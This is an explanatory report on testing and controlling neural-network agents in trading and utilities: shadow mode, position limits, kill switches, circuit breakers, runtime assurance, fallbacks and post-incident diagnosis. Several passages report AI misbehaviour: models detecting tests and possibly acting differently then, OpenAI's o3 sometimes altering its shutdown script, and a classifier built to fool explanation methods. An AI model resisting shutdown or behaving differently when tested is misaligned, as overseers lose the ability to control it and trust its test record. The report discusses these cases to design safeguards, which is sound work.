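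The main published design comes from Project Logos, the joint project with the BIS and the Bundesbank. Its researchers will compare portfolio managers based on language models with managers that follow fixed rules, under the same controlled conditions. They want to learn how the language models interpret information, divide their capital and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. If the fixed-rule managers also sell together, the cause may be the shock or the constraints rather than anything peculiar to language models.

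The BIS also lists tests under stress and uncertainty, and interventions that might change the agents' behaviour. Breeden mentioned one such intervention, which is to build public policy aims into the agents' objectives. The partners plan to produce a proof of concept and a report, but do not appear to have published any results. Business Quarter still described the project as ongoing in late November 2026.

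Project Logos should be more useful for studying herding over days or weeks than a crash that unfolds in seconds, because its agents choose portfolios and don't compete to place orders first. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how difficult it is to control both individual agents and how they interact.

### Real equipment, then live inputs

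In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the network to the real controllers, or exact copies, while a computer simulates the water, power or traffic. The test can reveal wrong units, lost messages and faults in the links between systems, such as when a message switch kept resending one flight plan to the British air traffic computers.

Testing with the real equipment can also reveal the effect of delays that a simulation leaves out. Suppose a controller measures how far a voltage is from its target each second and adjusts the voltage by the full error it measured. In a simulation with instant readings, an error of 1 unit disappears after one step. If each reading is a second old, the same controller makes the error go 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and so on, and the voltage never settles.

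Staff should take part too. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that some high-impact tasks in a grid control room are so rare that a person may never perform them in a whole career, but must still be able to. Taking over from a failed network could easily become such a task. The engineers can end this stage when the equipment, the fallback and the staff have coped with every planned fault at real speed. This stage can't prove that failures are rare, because three million one-minute trials on one test rig would take almost six years. The physical process is also still simulated, and the simulation may contain its designers' mistakes.

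Finally, the company can run the network in shadow mode, recording its outputs on live inputs without acting on them. This exposes the network to late readings, sensor repairs and new customers that the earlier tests left out. The company can also examine each case in which the network would have acted differently from the staff, who will sometimes have been wrong.

A shadow run produces evidence slowly. The hilltop network makes 96 decisions a day, or 8,640 in 90 days. If none is dangerous and the decisions are independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous decisions is one in 2,880, or about one a month. A 90-day run in summer also wouldn't test the network on frozen pipes, so the company should set both a minimum number of decisions and a list of seasons and events that the run must include.

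During shadow running, the network's decisions also do not affect the data it receives next. If the network would have left the pump on at noon but the staff turned it off, the next reading shows the water level that the staff produced. Several mistakes that would have added up to an overflow therefore appear as separate small disagreements. Similarly, the orders that a trading network records do not move the market price. More shadow running cannot solve this problem, so the company will still be partly experimenting when it first gives the network real control.

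### Agents that can recognise a test

All these tests assume that a system behaves the same in testing as in use, but agents built on language models may not. Breeden noted evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in real situations. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Newer models are probably at least as good.

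If a trading agent keeps to its limits only when it detects a test, even a million successful trials are no evidence of how it will trade with real money. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software its engineers had written to recognise emissions tests and fully control pollution only during them. A model can recognise a test and still behave normally, but a language model could also learn in training to behave differently during tests, without anybody intending it.

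Testers can make the test more realistic with plausible account names, untidy data and ordinary interruptions. They can also give the agent the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, and compare its behaviour. A difference shows that the earlier results are unreliable, but no difference is only mildly reassuring, because the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

Shadow mode helps because the inputs are real, though an agent that sends an order and then sees its balance unchanged could infer that the order was not carried out. Testers could hide this by returning invented trades, but the agent would then be trading partly in a simulator again. A firm that plans to connect such an agent should therefore rely less on its test record than it would for a simple forecasting network, and more on limits the agent cannot change.

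## Limits, automatic halts and manual fallback

A safeguard against an opaque network has to depend on things people can measure from outside it, such as the size of an order or the water level in a tank, so that it can work even if nobody knows why the network acted. Firms and exchanges arrange these safeguards in layers. The inner ones check each action before it takes effect, and the outer ones halt trading for a whole firm or market.

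### Limits inside a trading firm

If a network normally sends orders for up to 1,000 shares at prices within 0.5% of the last trade, the firm might block any order that is for more than 5,000 shares or priced more than 2% away from the last trade. These limits stop an order with a misplaced decimal point, whatever caused the error. The firm also needs limits on orders per second and on its total position, because a flood of ordinary orders, like those from Knight Capital's router, would pass the checks on each order.

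A position limit has to count orders still waiting at the exchange. Suppose the limit is 100,000 shares, the firm holds 80,000, and the network sends five orders to buy 10,000 each. Any one of them would leave the firm within its limit, but together they would take it to 130,000. The checking program should accept two and block the other three.

Losses can exceed a loss limit because prices can jump past it. A firm with $50 million of shares and a loss limit of $1 million loses $2.5 million if the price drops 5% in one step. To keep the loss from such a jump below $1 million, it would have to hold less than $20 million of shares. The limit is still useful against a slow run of bad trades. If it only blocks new purchases, it also avoids the automatic sales that would push a falling price down further.

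Ordinary code should enforce these limits using the exchange's confirmations, and the network should be unable to change them. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion of this separation among bankers, technologists and regulators. The minutes use the term "execution boundary" for controls that separate a language-model agent's reasoning from the fixed code that carries out its actions. Members thought the techniques for building such controls were increasingly well established.

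### What a kill switch leaves behind

Limits can be too loose for a fault nobody imagined, so Hall argued that trading algorithms must also have outside human oversight, including a kill switch. A firm's kill switch typically cancels all waiting orders and blocks new ones. It should act at the connection to the exchange, so that it works whatever the neural network is doing.

For a language-model agent, the switch should revoke passwords and network access, which is a much stronger safeguard than a message asking the agent to stop. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that some models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes altered the script meant to shut them down, even when told to allow the shutdown.

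Cancelling orders does not remove the positions a firm already holds. Suppose a market maker has bought $300 million of shares and sold $300 million of index futures, so that a fall in the market costs it almost nothing. Its network starts to close both positions, but someone halts it after it has closed the futures and before it has sold the shares. A 2% fall in the market would now cost the firm about $6 million. Selling all the shares at once might cost more, so the firm should decide in advance who will reduce the position, how fast, and which simple program they will use.

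### Pauses in one share or the whole market

Exchanges can pause trading without knowing which firm is at fault. In the United States, they keep each share's trades within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. With a 5% band and an average of $25, for example, the share can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the cheapest offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the highest bid rises to the top, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders at that price. If they don't, its trading pauses for five minutes.

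The other main safeguard is the market-wide circuit breaker. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) describes three thresholds measured from the S&P 500's previous close. A traders' reference page, *Circuit Breaker*, gives the levels and times.

| Safeguard | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Band for shares in large companies, above $3 | 5% from the recent average | 15 seconds to clear, then a 5-minute pause |
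| Band for most other shares above $3 | 10% | The same |
| Band for shares from $0.75 to $3 | 20% | The same |
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% before 3:25 p.m. | 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide, level 2 | S&P 500 down 13% before 3:25 p.m. | 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide, level 3 | S&P 500 down 20% at any time | Market closes for the day |

The bands for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the day. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from the body that runs the single-share bands, counted 97,195 times in 2025 when a price reached the edge of its band. Only 10,763 of these (11.1%) led to a pause, an average of about 43 a day, so most cleared within 15 seconds. The count does not show how many pauses came from faulty programs, since important news can also trigger one.

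Because the band follows the average price, a price that falls slowly may never reach its edge. If a large company's shares fall by 1% a minute and trades arrive evenly, the average stays only about 2.5% above the current price. Delays in updating the average can widen the gap to about 4%, which is still inside the band. The shares could lose 45% in an hour without triggering a pause. The market-wide thresholds don't have this weakness, because they are measured from the previous day's close, which stays fixed, but they halt trading only if the whole index falls.

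The stock, options and futures exchanges coordinate market-wide halts, according to Nasdaq's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions*. Without this coordination, traders could keep selling futures while share trading was halted. Futures also have their own price limits. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) listed limits of 7%, 13% and 20% on falls in some share-index futures, and an overnight limit of 5% in either direction. The Chicago exchange later widened its overnight limit to 7%.

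The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) extends price bands for shares to overnight trading, between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. Exchanges expect to introduce these wider bands on 6 December 2026. The lower edge will be 20% below the closing price or the last price at 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper edge will be 20% above whichever is higher. If a share closes at $50 and its last price at 7:45 p.m. is $52, its overnight band will run from $40 to $62.40.

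Trading will not pause automatically when a share's price reaches the edge of its overnight band. The exchange that lists the share can halt trading, but must then keep it halted for the rest of the night. MEMX, an exchange operator, had questioned in *Evolving Investor Protections for 24 Hour Trading* (2025) whether halts help when the band has a fixed centre. A faulty network could keep trading across a wide range of prices when few people are watching, so a firm that trades overnight should set much tighter limits of its own.

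### A market-wide stop for faulty AI models

In June 2026 Breeden raised the possibility of a control like a circuit breaker, which would restrict or halt trading across the whole market if faulty AI models set off a crash. She presented it as a question for the Bank of England's simulations to explore, along with whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough. She proposed no specific rules, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026).

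A stop that applies only to AI orders requires a way to identify them. European trading records include a code for the algorithm that chose or executed a trade, but the code does not show whether a neural network was involved. At the currency dealer described by FMSB, only some of the steps behind a trade use AI, so regulators would have to decide whether the resulting order counts as AI. Business Quarter reports that financial firms will also need to establish which system began a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Without reliable labels, a firm could avoid the stop by passing its network's decisions through a simpler program.

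The trigger is harder to design because somebody would have to show that a model was faulty while prices were still falling. Investigators needed nearly five months to publish their findings on the flash crash of 2010. Networks can also push a market down together when each one works as intended, and a stop that required a fault would not apply in that case. A workable trigger would therefore need to depend on something an exchange can measure immediately, such as a 5% fall in ten minutes in which labelled orders made up most of the selling. Bad news could produce the same figures, so false alarms would be unavoidable.

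Stopping only AI orders could also deepen a fall. In the earlier example of ten firms, each seller adds 0.1 to *k*, the further percentage fall that follows each 1% fall, and each buyer subtracts 0.1. If nine firms sell, eight of them through AI, and the tenth does not trade, stopping the AI orders lowers *k* from 0.9 to 0.1, and a 2% shock ends in a fall of 2.2% instead of 20%. But if six firms sell and four buy, and AI directs three of the sellers and all four buyers, the stop raises *k* from 0.2 to 0.3, and the same shock ends in a fall of 2.9% instead of 2.5%. The authority using the stop would need to know what AI systems were buying as well as what they were selling.

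Somebody also needs the power to halt trading. The market fall in 2010 took about 13 minutes, too little time for several regulators to agree by telephone. An exchange could start the halt automatically and leave a named official to extend or end it. If only British exchanges halted trading, the same models could continue to sell in New York. The Bank of England's consortium discussed a related need for regulators to compare firms, which may be the only way to detect some shared errors.

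A working group within the consortium proposed four steps for handling unexpected behaviour by AI: identify the type of failure, detect its signs, decide the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls chosen in advance. In a fast market, containment would have to come before diagnosis. An ordinary circuit breaker already allows this, because it stops all trading at a set price without requiring anyone to label AI orders or prove a fault. An AI-only stop would let other trading continue, but the ordinary breaker is safer until regulators can identify AI orders reliably.

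The Bank has not committed to either approach. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, argued in September 2026 that society should keep the ability to intervene in the most advanced AI systems (Dina, 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*). He wanted to begin with rigorous testing, which regulators could later turn into standards for the financial system.

### Safety controllers and runtime assurance

A safety controller that can act without the network is the physical system's equivalent of an exchange's circuit breaker. It has its own sensor, simple logic and valve or switch. Refineries have used such controllers for decades. If a network leaves a pump running because the gauge it relies on is stuck, a separate float switch can still cut the power when the water gets too high.

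Runtime assurance intervenes earlier and keeps the process running. A monitor tracks the process while the network controls it, and switches control to a simple, verified controller before the process reaches a limit. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design in 2001 under the name Simplex. Its advantage is that engineers don't have to prove anything about the network, only that the monitor switches in time and that the simple controller can then keep the process safe.

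Suppose a network controls the valve that fills a tank. The water rises 10 cm a minute, and the valve takes three minutes to close, because closing it faster could send a damaging pressure wave through the pipe. If water enters at the full rate until the valve has shut, it will rise another 30 cm. The monitor must therefore switch while the water is still at least 30 cm below the brim.

That figure assumes perfect equipment. If the monitor reads the level once a minute, the water may already have risen 10 cm since the last reading, and the gauge may read 5 cm too low. A fuller calculation is

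margin = fastest rise × (time between readings + closing time) + gauge error

which gives 10 × (1 + 3) + 5 = 45 cm. If the network can also start a second pump that raises the rate to 15 cm a minute, the margin must be 65 cm, even if it has never used that pump. The calculation has to cover everything the network is able to do, since nobody can predict what it will do.

The American F-16 fighter has a similar system for avoiding the ground, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot has almost run out of time to avoid a crash, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It works the same way whether the pilot is unconscious or has misread an instrument. The US Air Force introduced it in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

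Runtime assurance works only where a simple controller can reach a safe state. Closing the valve prevents an overflow, but the town will eventually empty the tank, so the simple controller must also reopen the valve when the level is low. A driverless car on a motorway is much harder to protect this way, because it must recognise a clear place to stop before it can leave the traffic safely, and its fallback may need a neural network for that.

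### When a halt does harm

Halting one part of a system can disrupt other parts that depend on it. On the morning of 24 August 2015, American share prices opened sharply lower, and pauses in the trading of individual shares disrupted many exchange-traded funds. These funds hold a collection of shares and are themselves traded like shares. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy the fund when it costs less than its holdings and sell the shares it holds.

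InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported that safeguards against a market collapse kept nearly half of the shares held by these funds from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. Traders then had trouble valuing the funds. If half of a fund's holdings have no current price, and a trader thinks each could be worth 10% less than its last price, she may refuse to buy the fund unless it is 5% cheaper. As buyers withdrew, fund prices fell and set off more trading pauses.

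There were 1,278 pauses that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. According to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*, SEC chair Mary Jo White said some of these products appeared to have traded at sharp discounts to the value of their assets.

Delayed openings do not explain everything, because one large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares was also extremely volatile even though all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time. SEC economists found that 302 of 1,569 exchange-traded funds paused. A fund's size, usual trading volume and usual liquidity did not predict whether it would pause, so even a fund that was easy to trade on ordinary days could pause in a crisis. SEC staff also examined the lack of a uniform approach among exchanges, according to the law firm Katten. Exchanges later agreed not to resume trading in a paused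 share until its main exchange had reopened it.

Traders may also rush to sell before a halt, a pattern economists call the magnet effect. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the 5% threshold soon after 1 p.m. and the 7% threshold about six minutes after trading resumed.

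Three days later the index fell 5% within about 13 minutes of the opening, which triggered a pause. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about two minutes and the market closed, so investors had traded for only about a quarter of an hour that day. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after it had been in force for four trading days. The thresholds for the pause and the closure were only two percentage points apart, so anybody who needed to sell that day had reason to do so immediately. But the circuit breaker was not the only cause of the selling, because investors were also worried about a weaker currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

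*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a later theoretical study by Hui Chen and colleagues, showed how such a rule can make prices more volatile as they approach the threshold, and a halt more likely. American experience is more encouraging. The 7% threshold halted trading on four days in March 2020, but the index never fell by 13%, the next threshold. An industry working group concluded the following year that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, and the SEC made the market-wide rules permanent in 2022. The wider gap between American thresholds probably helped, because sellers had less reason to expect the market to close.

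Physical halts can do similar damage. Driverless taxis that stopped when they needed help blocked the roads around them, and a generator that disconnects to avoid damage can leave the rest of a grid short of power. Designers should therefore test how a halt affects everything connected to the halted part. Where a sudden stop is dangerous, they can have the system reduce the neural network's control in steps. For example, a battery controller could hold its output steady for a minute and then reduce it gradually while other generators take over.

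### Keeping a fallback usable

When the network stops, staff or another system must take over its work. CISA and its partners advise operators to plan how they would bypass or replace an AI system, and to include those steps in their existing safety and emergency procedures. A written plan is weak evidence that staff can carry it out in the time available, so the operator should rehearse the switch without warning the shift, time it, and measure how much work staff can handle. If manual control can meet only 70% of normal demand, the operator must also decide in advance which customers will get less.

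On 23 December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also disabled some of the remote-control equipment. Engineers drove to the substations, operated the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. They could do this because the manual controls still existed and staff knew how to use them.

Backup equipment can fail without anyone noticing because it is usually idle. If it fails at a rate of λ times a year and engineers test it every *T* years, the chance that it is broken when needed is roughly λ*T* / 2. A backup pump that fails once every five years has about a 10% chance of being broken when needed if engineers test it yearly, and about 0.8% if they test it monthly. These estimates assume that each test finds any fault and that engineers repair it immediately.

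A fuel depot at Buncefield in England lacked that protection on 11 December 2005. A tank's level gauge, which had already stuck 14 times in just over three months, stuck again while petrol was flowing in. An independent switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. British safety regulators later reported that staff had not fitted the padlock needed to hold the switch's test lever in place, because they did not understand what the padlock was for. More than 250,000 litres of petrol overflowed, and the explosion injured 43 people.

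A fallback also shouldn't depend on anything whose failure would stop the network too. If the network and its backup each fail on one day in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in a million days. But if 5% of each system's failures come from something they share, such as a power supply or a software library, both fail about once in 20,000 days, which is about fifty times as often. Britain's flight-planning backup shared its software with the main system and stopped when it processed the same message.

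Replacing one language model with another from the same cloud provider protects a trading firm against a bad model, but not against the provider's failure. Breeden asked whether important financial firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from bare machines. She also suggested that one institution might take over another's basic functions, citing a Ukrainian banking programme from 2022. She raised these ideas mainly for cyber attacks, but they would also help if a neural network failed. Full separation is expensive, so a firm might keep only its most basic services on the second system.

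The rule for reconnecting should prevent control from switching rapidly back and forth. If a tank's monitor takes over when the water is 65 cm below the brim and returns control at 66 cm, the network may immediately open the valve again. The operator could instead require the water to fall to 150 cm below the brim and stay there for an hour, while the network runs in shadow mode and a second person compares its commands with those of the simple controller. A company with many tanks should reconnect one and watch it for a full day before reconnecting the rest, because they may all have the same fault.

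Engineers who have not found the cause by then can still reconnect the network if they know which conditions came before the failure and the monitor can detect them. For example, if the network failed when two pumps started within a minute of each other, the monitor can switch to the simple controller whenever that happens again. If engineers cannot identify such conditions, the network should stay in an advisory role.

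## Finding the cause of a decision nobody can explain

Engineers can often find the cause of a bad decision without examining the network's weights. They reproduce the failure, then change one thing at a time until it goes away. This only works if somebody recorded the network's inputs and kept a copy of the version that was running.

### Six steps after one bad night

The work goes in this order:

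1. Make the system safe.
2. Preserve the evidence.
3. Reproduce the decision.
4. Decide whether the data, the model, the integration or the environment was at fault.
5. Change one input at a time.
6. Test the suspected cause on fresh cases.

Suppose the network at the hilltop tank leaves the pump running at 3 a.m. when the tank is 97% full, and a float switch cuts the power. The duty operator switches the network off and hands control of the pump to the simple controller. She does not restart or retrain the network, because either could erase the state that produced the decision. Engineers copy the logs before the system overwrites them and save the exact weights. They also leave the level gauge in place until someone has checked its reading against another measurement.

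Next they feed the recorded inputs to the saved network on a separate computer. If it turns the pump on again, they can study the failure without time pressure. If it doesn't, the replay differed from the original run in some way that mattered, such as a different version of the network, earlier readings missing from its memory, or slightly different rounding on other hardware. If the system has built-in randomness, they need to replay the inputs many times. For example, if an agent takes the bad action in 3% of runs, there is a 22% chance that 50 replays will never show it, and it takes about 100 to cut that chance to 5%.

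The fourth step narrows the search:

| Possible fault | What engineers check | Finding at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whether the inputs and training examples match independent measurements | The gauge agrees with the float switch |
| Integration | Whether a value changed or arrived late between components | Units and times match |
| Environment | Whether conditions were outside the training data | Price and temperature both were |
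| Model | Whether the output was wrong although the inputs were correct and familiar | Unlikely, since two inputs were unfamiliar |

Conventional programs can do part of this sorting. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, tested detectors that decide whether an odd reading comes from a real change in the process, a faulty instrument, or data corrupted on the way to the screen. The detectors were right in 234 of 260 simulated incidents (90%). Four small language models given the same evidence were right in 47–59%. Given only the raw readings, two of them answered "faulty instrument" almost every time.

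The language models did worst on corrupted data, an integration fault. They recognised between 20 and 57 of the 100 cases, while the detectors recognised all of them. Klymenko had repaired such a fault in open-source industrial software, which mishandled very large whole numbers and so produced a wrong reading from a working instrument. The models tested were far smaller than today's leading ones, which might do better.

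Klymenko prefers to let the detectors decide the cause and use a language model only to put it into words. Automatic checks reject any text that names another cause or contains an invented number. By Klymenko's own rating, 46 of 50 accepted explanations were faithful to the evidence. But in the 26 incidents that the detectors got wrong, every accepted explanation repeated the wrong cause in equally fluent prose, so an operator can't judge the diagnosis by the quality of the explanation.

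Sometimes the bad data are in the training set, where replaying the decision would not reveal them. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a method that traces a wrong answer back to the training examples that did most to cause it. When a network classified a sheep as a dog, these examples included a picture of a dalmatian that resembled the sheep and one of a dog and a sheep together.

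At the tank, two inputs were outside the training range. The night was the coldest on record, and the electricity price had fallen below zero, as it can when wind farms produce more than people use. The engineers replay the decision with one input changed each time:

| Input changed | Recorded value | Trial value | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | On |
| Air temperature | −14 °C | 2 °C | On |
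| Electricity price | −£20 per MWh | £20 per MWh | Off |
| Forecast demand | 520 m³ an hour | 400 m³ an hour | On |

The price is now the most likely cause. However, changing one input at a time can miss a cause. If either a negative price or extreme cold had been enough by itself to keep the pump on, changing only one of them would have made no difference. Engineers who find nothing should therefore try changing inputs in pairs. With 20 inputs, there are 190 pairs to test.

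Before the last step, the engineers write down their prediction that the network will leave the pump on whenever the tank is nearly full and the price is below zero. They then run the network on 40 situations not used in the search, half of them with negative prices. If the pump stays on in all 20 negative-price situations and in none of the others, the explanation is well supported, although exceptions could still make up as much as 14% of such situations. If it stays on in only eight of the 20, a negative price is at most part of the cause, and the engineers look for what else those eight have in common.

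### What the log must already contain

Nobody can collect this evidence after the event. Six kinds of record make the procedure possible:

| Record | What engineers need it for |
|---|---|
| Exact inputs, as the network received them | Replaying the decision |
| Model version, with its weights and settings | Telling whether an update caused the failure |
| Random settings | Repeating a decision that involved chance |
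| Timestamps from synchronised clocks | Putting events in order |
| Outputs, including any that a limit blocked | Finding earlier signs of the same fault |
| Overrides, and who made them | Separating the network's actions from the staff's |

Averages can hide the input that caused a decision, so operators need the exact inputs. If the gauge reads zero for two seconds and the network acts on the zero, the hourly average of the level drops only from 97% to 96.9%. Storage is rarely a problem for a waterworks, since a network that reads 200 numbers every 15 minutes produces about 56 megabytes a year. A trading network reads far more, so a firm might keep full inputs for a few days and save the relevant hours permanently after an incident.

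CISA and its partners advise operators to log timestamps, inputs and outputs, and to identify the AI system in the logs separately from people and other machines. Without that separate identity, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the neural network, an engineer or a maintenance script moved a valve. Tirupati and Fu (2025), in *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML*, a presentation from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, list reproducibility and traceability among the requirements for grid software. Their reasons include maintaining a reliable power supply, legal disputes and financial consequences.

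Practice seems to be well behind this. In October 2026 an expert told Wilden, who was reporting on American utilities for a trade publication, that most of them "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why." This is one unnamed person's judgement, not a survey or an admission by the utilities. It is plausible, because reconstructing a decision requires a company to save much more than the model. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) points out that an AI system's behaviour also depends on its data, configurations and policies, and that some models do not give the same output twice.

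### Dividing a decision among its inputs

Feature attribution is meant to show which inputs mattered without a long series of trials. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly. Each member's share is the amount that member adds on joining the group, averaged over every possible joining order. For a network, the members are the inputs, and each input is held at an ordinary baseline value until it joins.

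Suppose a network advises a grid operator on how much spare generation to schedule. Its baseline recommendation, for a mild, windy evening, is 300 MW. Cold weather alone raises this to 500 MW, and still air alone raises it to 600 MW. Tonight is both cold and still, and the network recommends 900 MW.

| Order of joining | Cold adds | Still air adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cold first | 500 − 300 = 200 | 900 − 500 = 400 |
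| Still air first | 900 − 600 = 300 | 600 − 300 = 300 |
| Average | 250 | 350 |

The Shapley values are 250 MW for cold and 350 MW for still air. They always add up to the difference from the baseline, here 600 MW, and this property is a large part of their appeal. With 20 inputs there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so programs such as SHAP estimate the averages from a sample of orders or use shortcuts for particular types of model.

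An attribution can be exactly right and still say little about the next decision. Let *c* be 1 on a cold evening and 0 on a mild one, and let *w* be 1 when the air is still and 0 when it is windy. Two networks have learned these rules:

first network: reserve = 300 + 300*c* + 300*w*
second network: reserve = 300 + 600*cw*

On a cold, still evening, both networks recommend 900 MW. In the first, each input adds 300 MW whatever the order. In the second, the input introduced first adds nothing and the other adds 600 MW, so each averages 300 MW over the two orders and the attributions are the same as for the first network.

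| Evening | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, windy | 300 MW | 300 MW |
| Cold, windy | 600 MW | 300 MW |
| Mild, still | 600 MW | 300 MW |
| Cold, still | 900 MW | 900 MW |

If the next evening is cold and windy, an operator who has learned that cold adds 300 MW will expect a recommendation of 600 MW. The second network recommends 300 MW, which leaves the operator 300 MW short if the grid needs 600 MW. The program had already run the network on that combination to compute the attribution, but averaging the runs hid the difference, so engineers would do better to look at the separate runs.

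### How attributions mislead

The choice of baseline can change the answer completely. If the operator in the first example compares tonight with a cold, windy evening, the method attributes 0 MW to the cold and 400 MW to the still air. Both answers are correct, because each compares tonight with a different baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of these methods to choices that users never state, including the baseline and how a program samples altered inputs. It also warns against reading an attribution as a causal explanation, which is what an engineer usually wants.

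Altered inputs can also be unrealistic. If a program sets the temperature to a mild baseline but keeps heating demand at its midwinter level, the network receives data for an evening that could never occur and that its training did not prepare it for. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to exploit this weakness. They built a classifier that based its decisions about real people on race but switched to a harmless rule when it detected the artificial cases that two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, generate. The explanations often showed the harmless rule.

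Some methods of explaining a network's decisions hardly depend on what the network has learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that certain heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered, looked much the same after they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. An engineer can run the same check in an afternoon to rule out explanations that don't reflect what the network learned.

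Different explanation methods also give conflicting results for the same decision. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists in 2022, and most said they often saw such conflicts. The data scientists had no principled way to resolve them, and some trusted the method they knew best. This is a serious problem in an investigation, where the choice of method could decide which supplier gets the blame.

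### Whether explanations help people find faults

Even a correct explanation may not help the person who reads it. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because the extra detail distracted them.

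Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested explanations like those an engineer might see on a sensor chart. They showed 200 people wavy lines with a highlighted region and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each line. Because the researchers had built the AI, they knew which region mattered to its classification and could make the highlighting overlap that region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each person did 20 practice trials in which they saw the AI's answer after making a prediction, then 20 trials in which they did not.

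People predicted less accurately with 70% overlap than with perfect highlighting, and a further drop to 55% made no difference. Even with perfect highlighting, only some people predicted much better than chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their results only when the highlighting was perfect, and investigators can't know in advance whether it is. The task was artificial, so engineers who know their plant might do better.

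*CoAX* (2026) cites other experiments in which explanations hurt, including one where SHAP reduced people's understanding, and argues that researchers should study the reasoning errors people make when using explanations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) offers one reason for such failures in image tasks. A heat map shows which part of the picture led to the decision, but not which property of that part mattered. When two classes look alike in the same places, the map doesn't help people, however faithful it is. For example, a map that highlights the whole outline of a misclassified cyclist would not show engineers which property of the cyclist led to the error.

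An attribution is best used to choose which input to change first. A wrong attribution does little harm, because operators will see in the replay that changing that input makes no difference.

### Reading the mechanism itself

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what a network computes internally. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the numbers in one layer of the original as a combination of a few items from a long list. They hope that each item, called a feature, has one meaning, such as "the series has just risen sharply". If a demand forecast went wrong, engineers could then check whether a faulty sensor had set off that feature.

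*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) applied the method to a forecasting model with 710 million weights. Some features responded to seasonal patterns, others to trends or sudden jumps. To test whether they mattered, Mishra removed them one at a time in 392 trials, and the forecasts got worse every time. At a middle layer where features for sudden jumps were common, removing 64 features together raised the forecast error from 2.61 to 25.32. But 82.8% of the 49,152 features had no label, so an engineer who traced a bad forecast to a feature would usually not know what the feature responded to.

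The 392 results are also weaker than they look. In the largest set of trials, at the last layer of the part that reads the data, removing any one of 200 features raised the error by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average and 2.44 at most. Yet removing all 200 together left the error almost unchanged, at 3.58 instead of 3.59. These findings are hard to reconcile if each feature mattered. The near-constant increase more likely came from the procedure, which replaces the network's own numbers with the autoencoder's imperfect copy in every trial.

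*On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) looks for the layers where forecasting models represent trends, jumps and changes in volatility. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) argues that these models do not need superposition, the packing of several meanings into the same units, which makes language models hard to read. If that holds for the forecasting models companies use, they may become readable sooner than language models. Automatic feature labels also need checking. *DECODE* (2026) sorts their errors by what the labelling program missed, such as the context in which a feature is active.

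Comparable studies of networks that trade or run machinery are hard to find. The nearest result for a control task is a 2025 study by Thomas Bush and colleagues of a network trained by reinforcement learning to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. They found internal signals that indicated where the network would move and push the boxes several steps later, and altering those signals changed its route accordingly. Operators could use a similar signal in a plant controller to spot a bad action in advance, but the result may not carry over to a plant, because Sokoban has a few simple rules and no faulty sensors.

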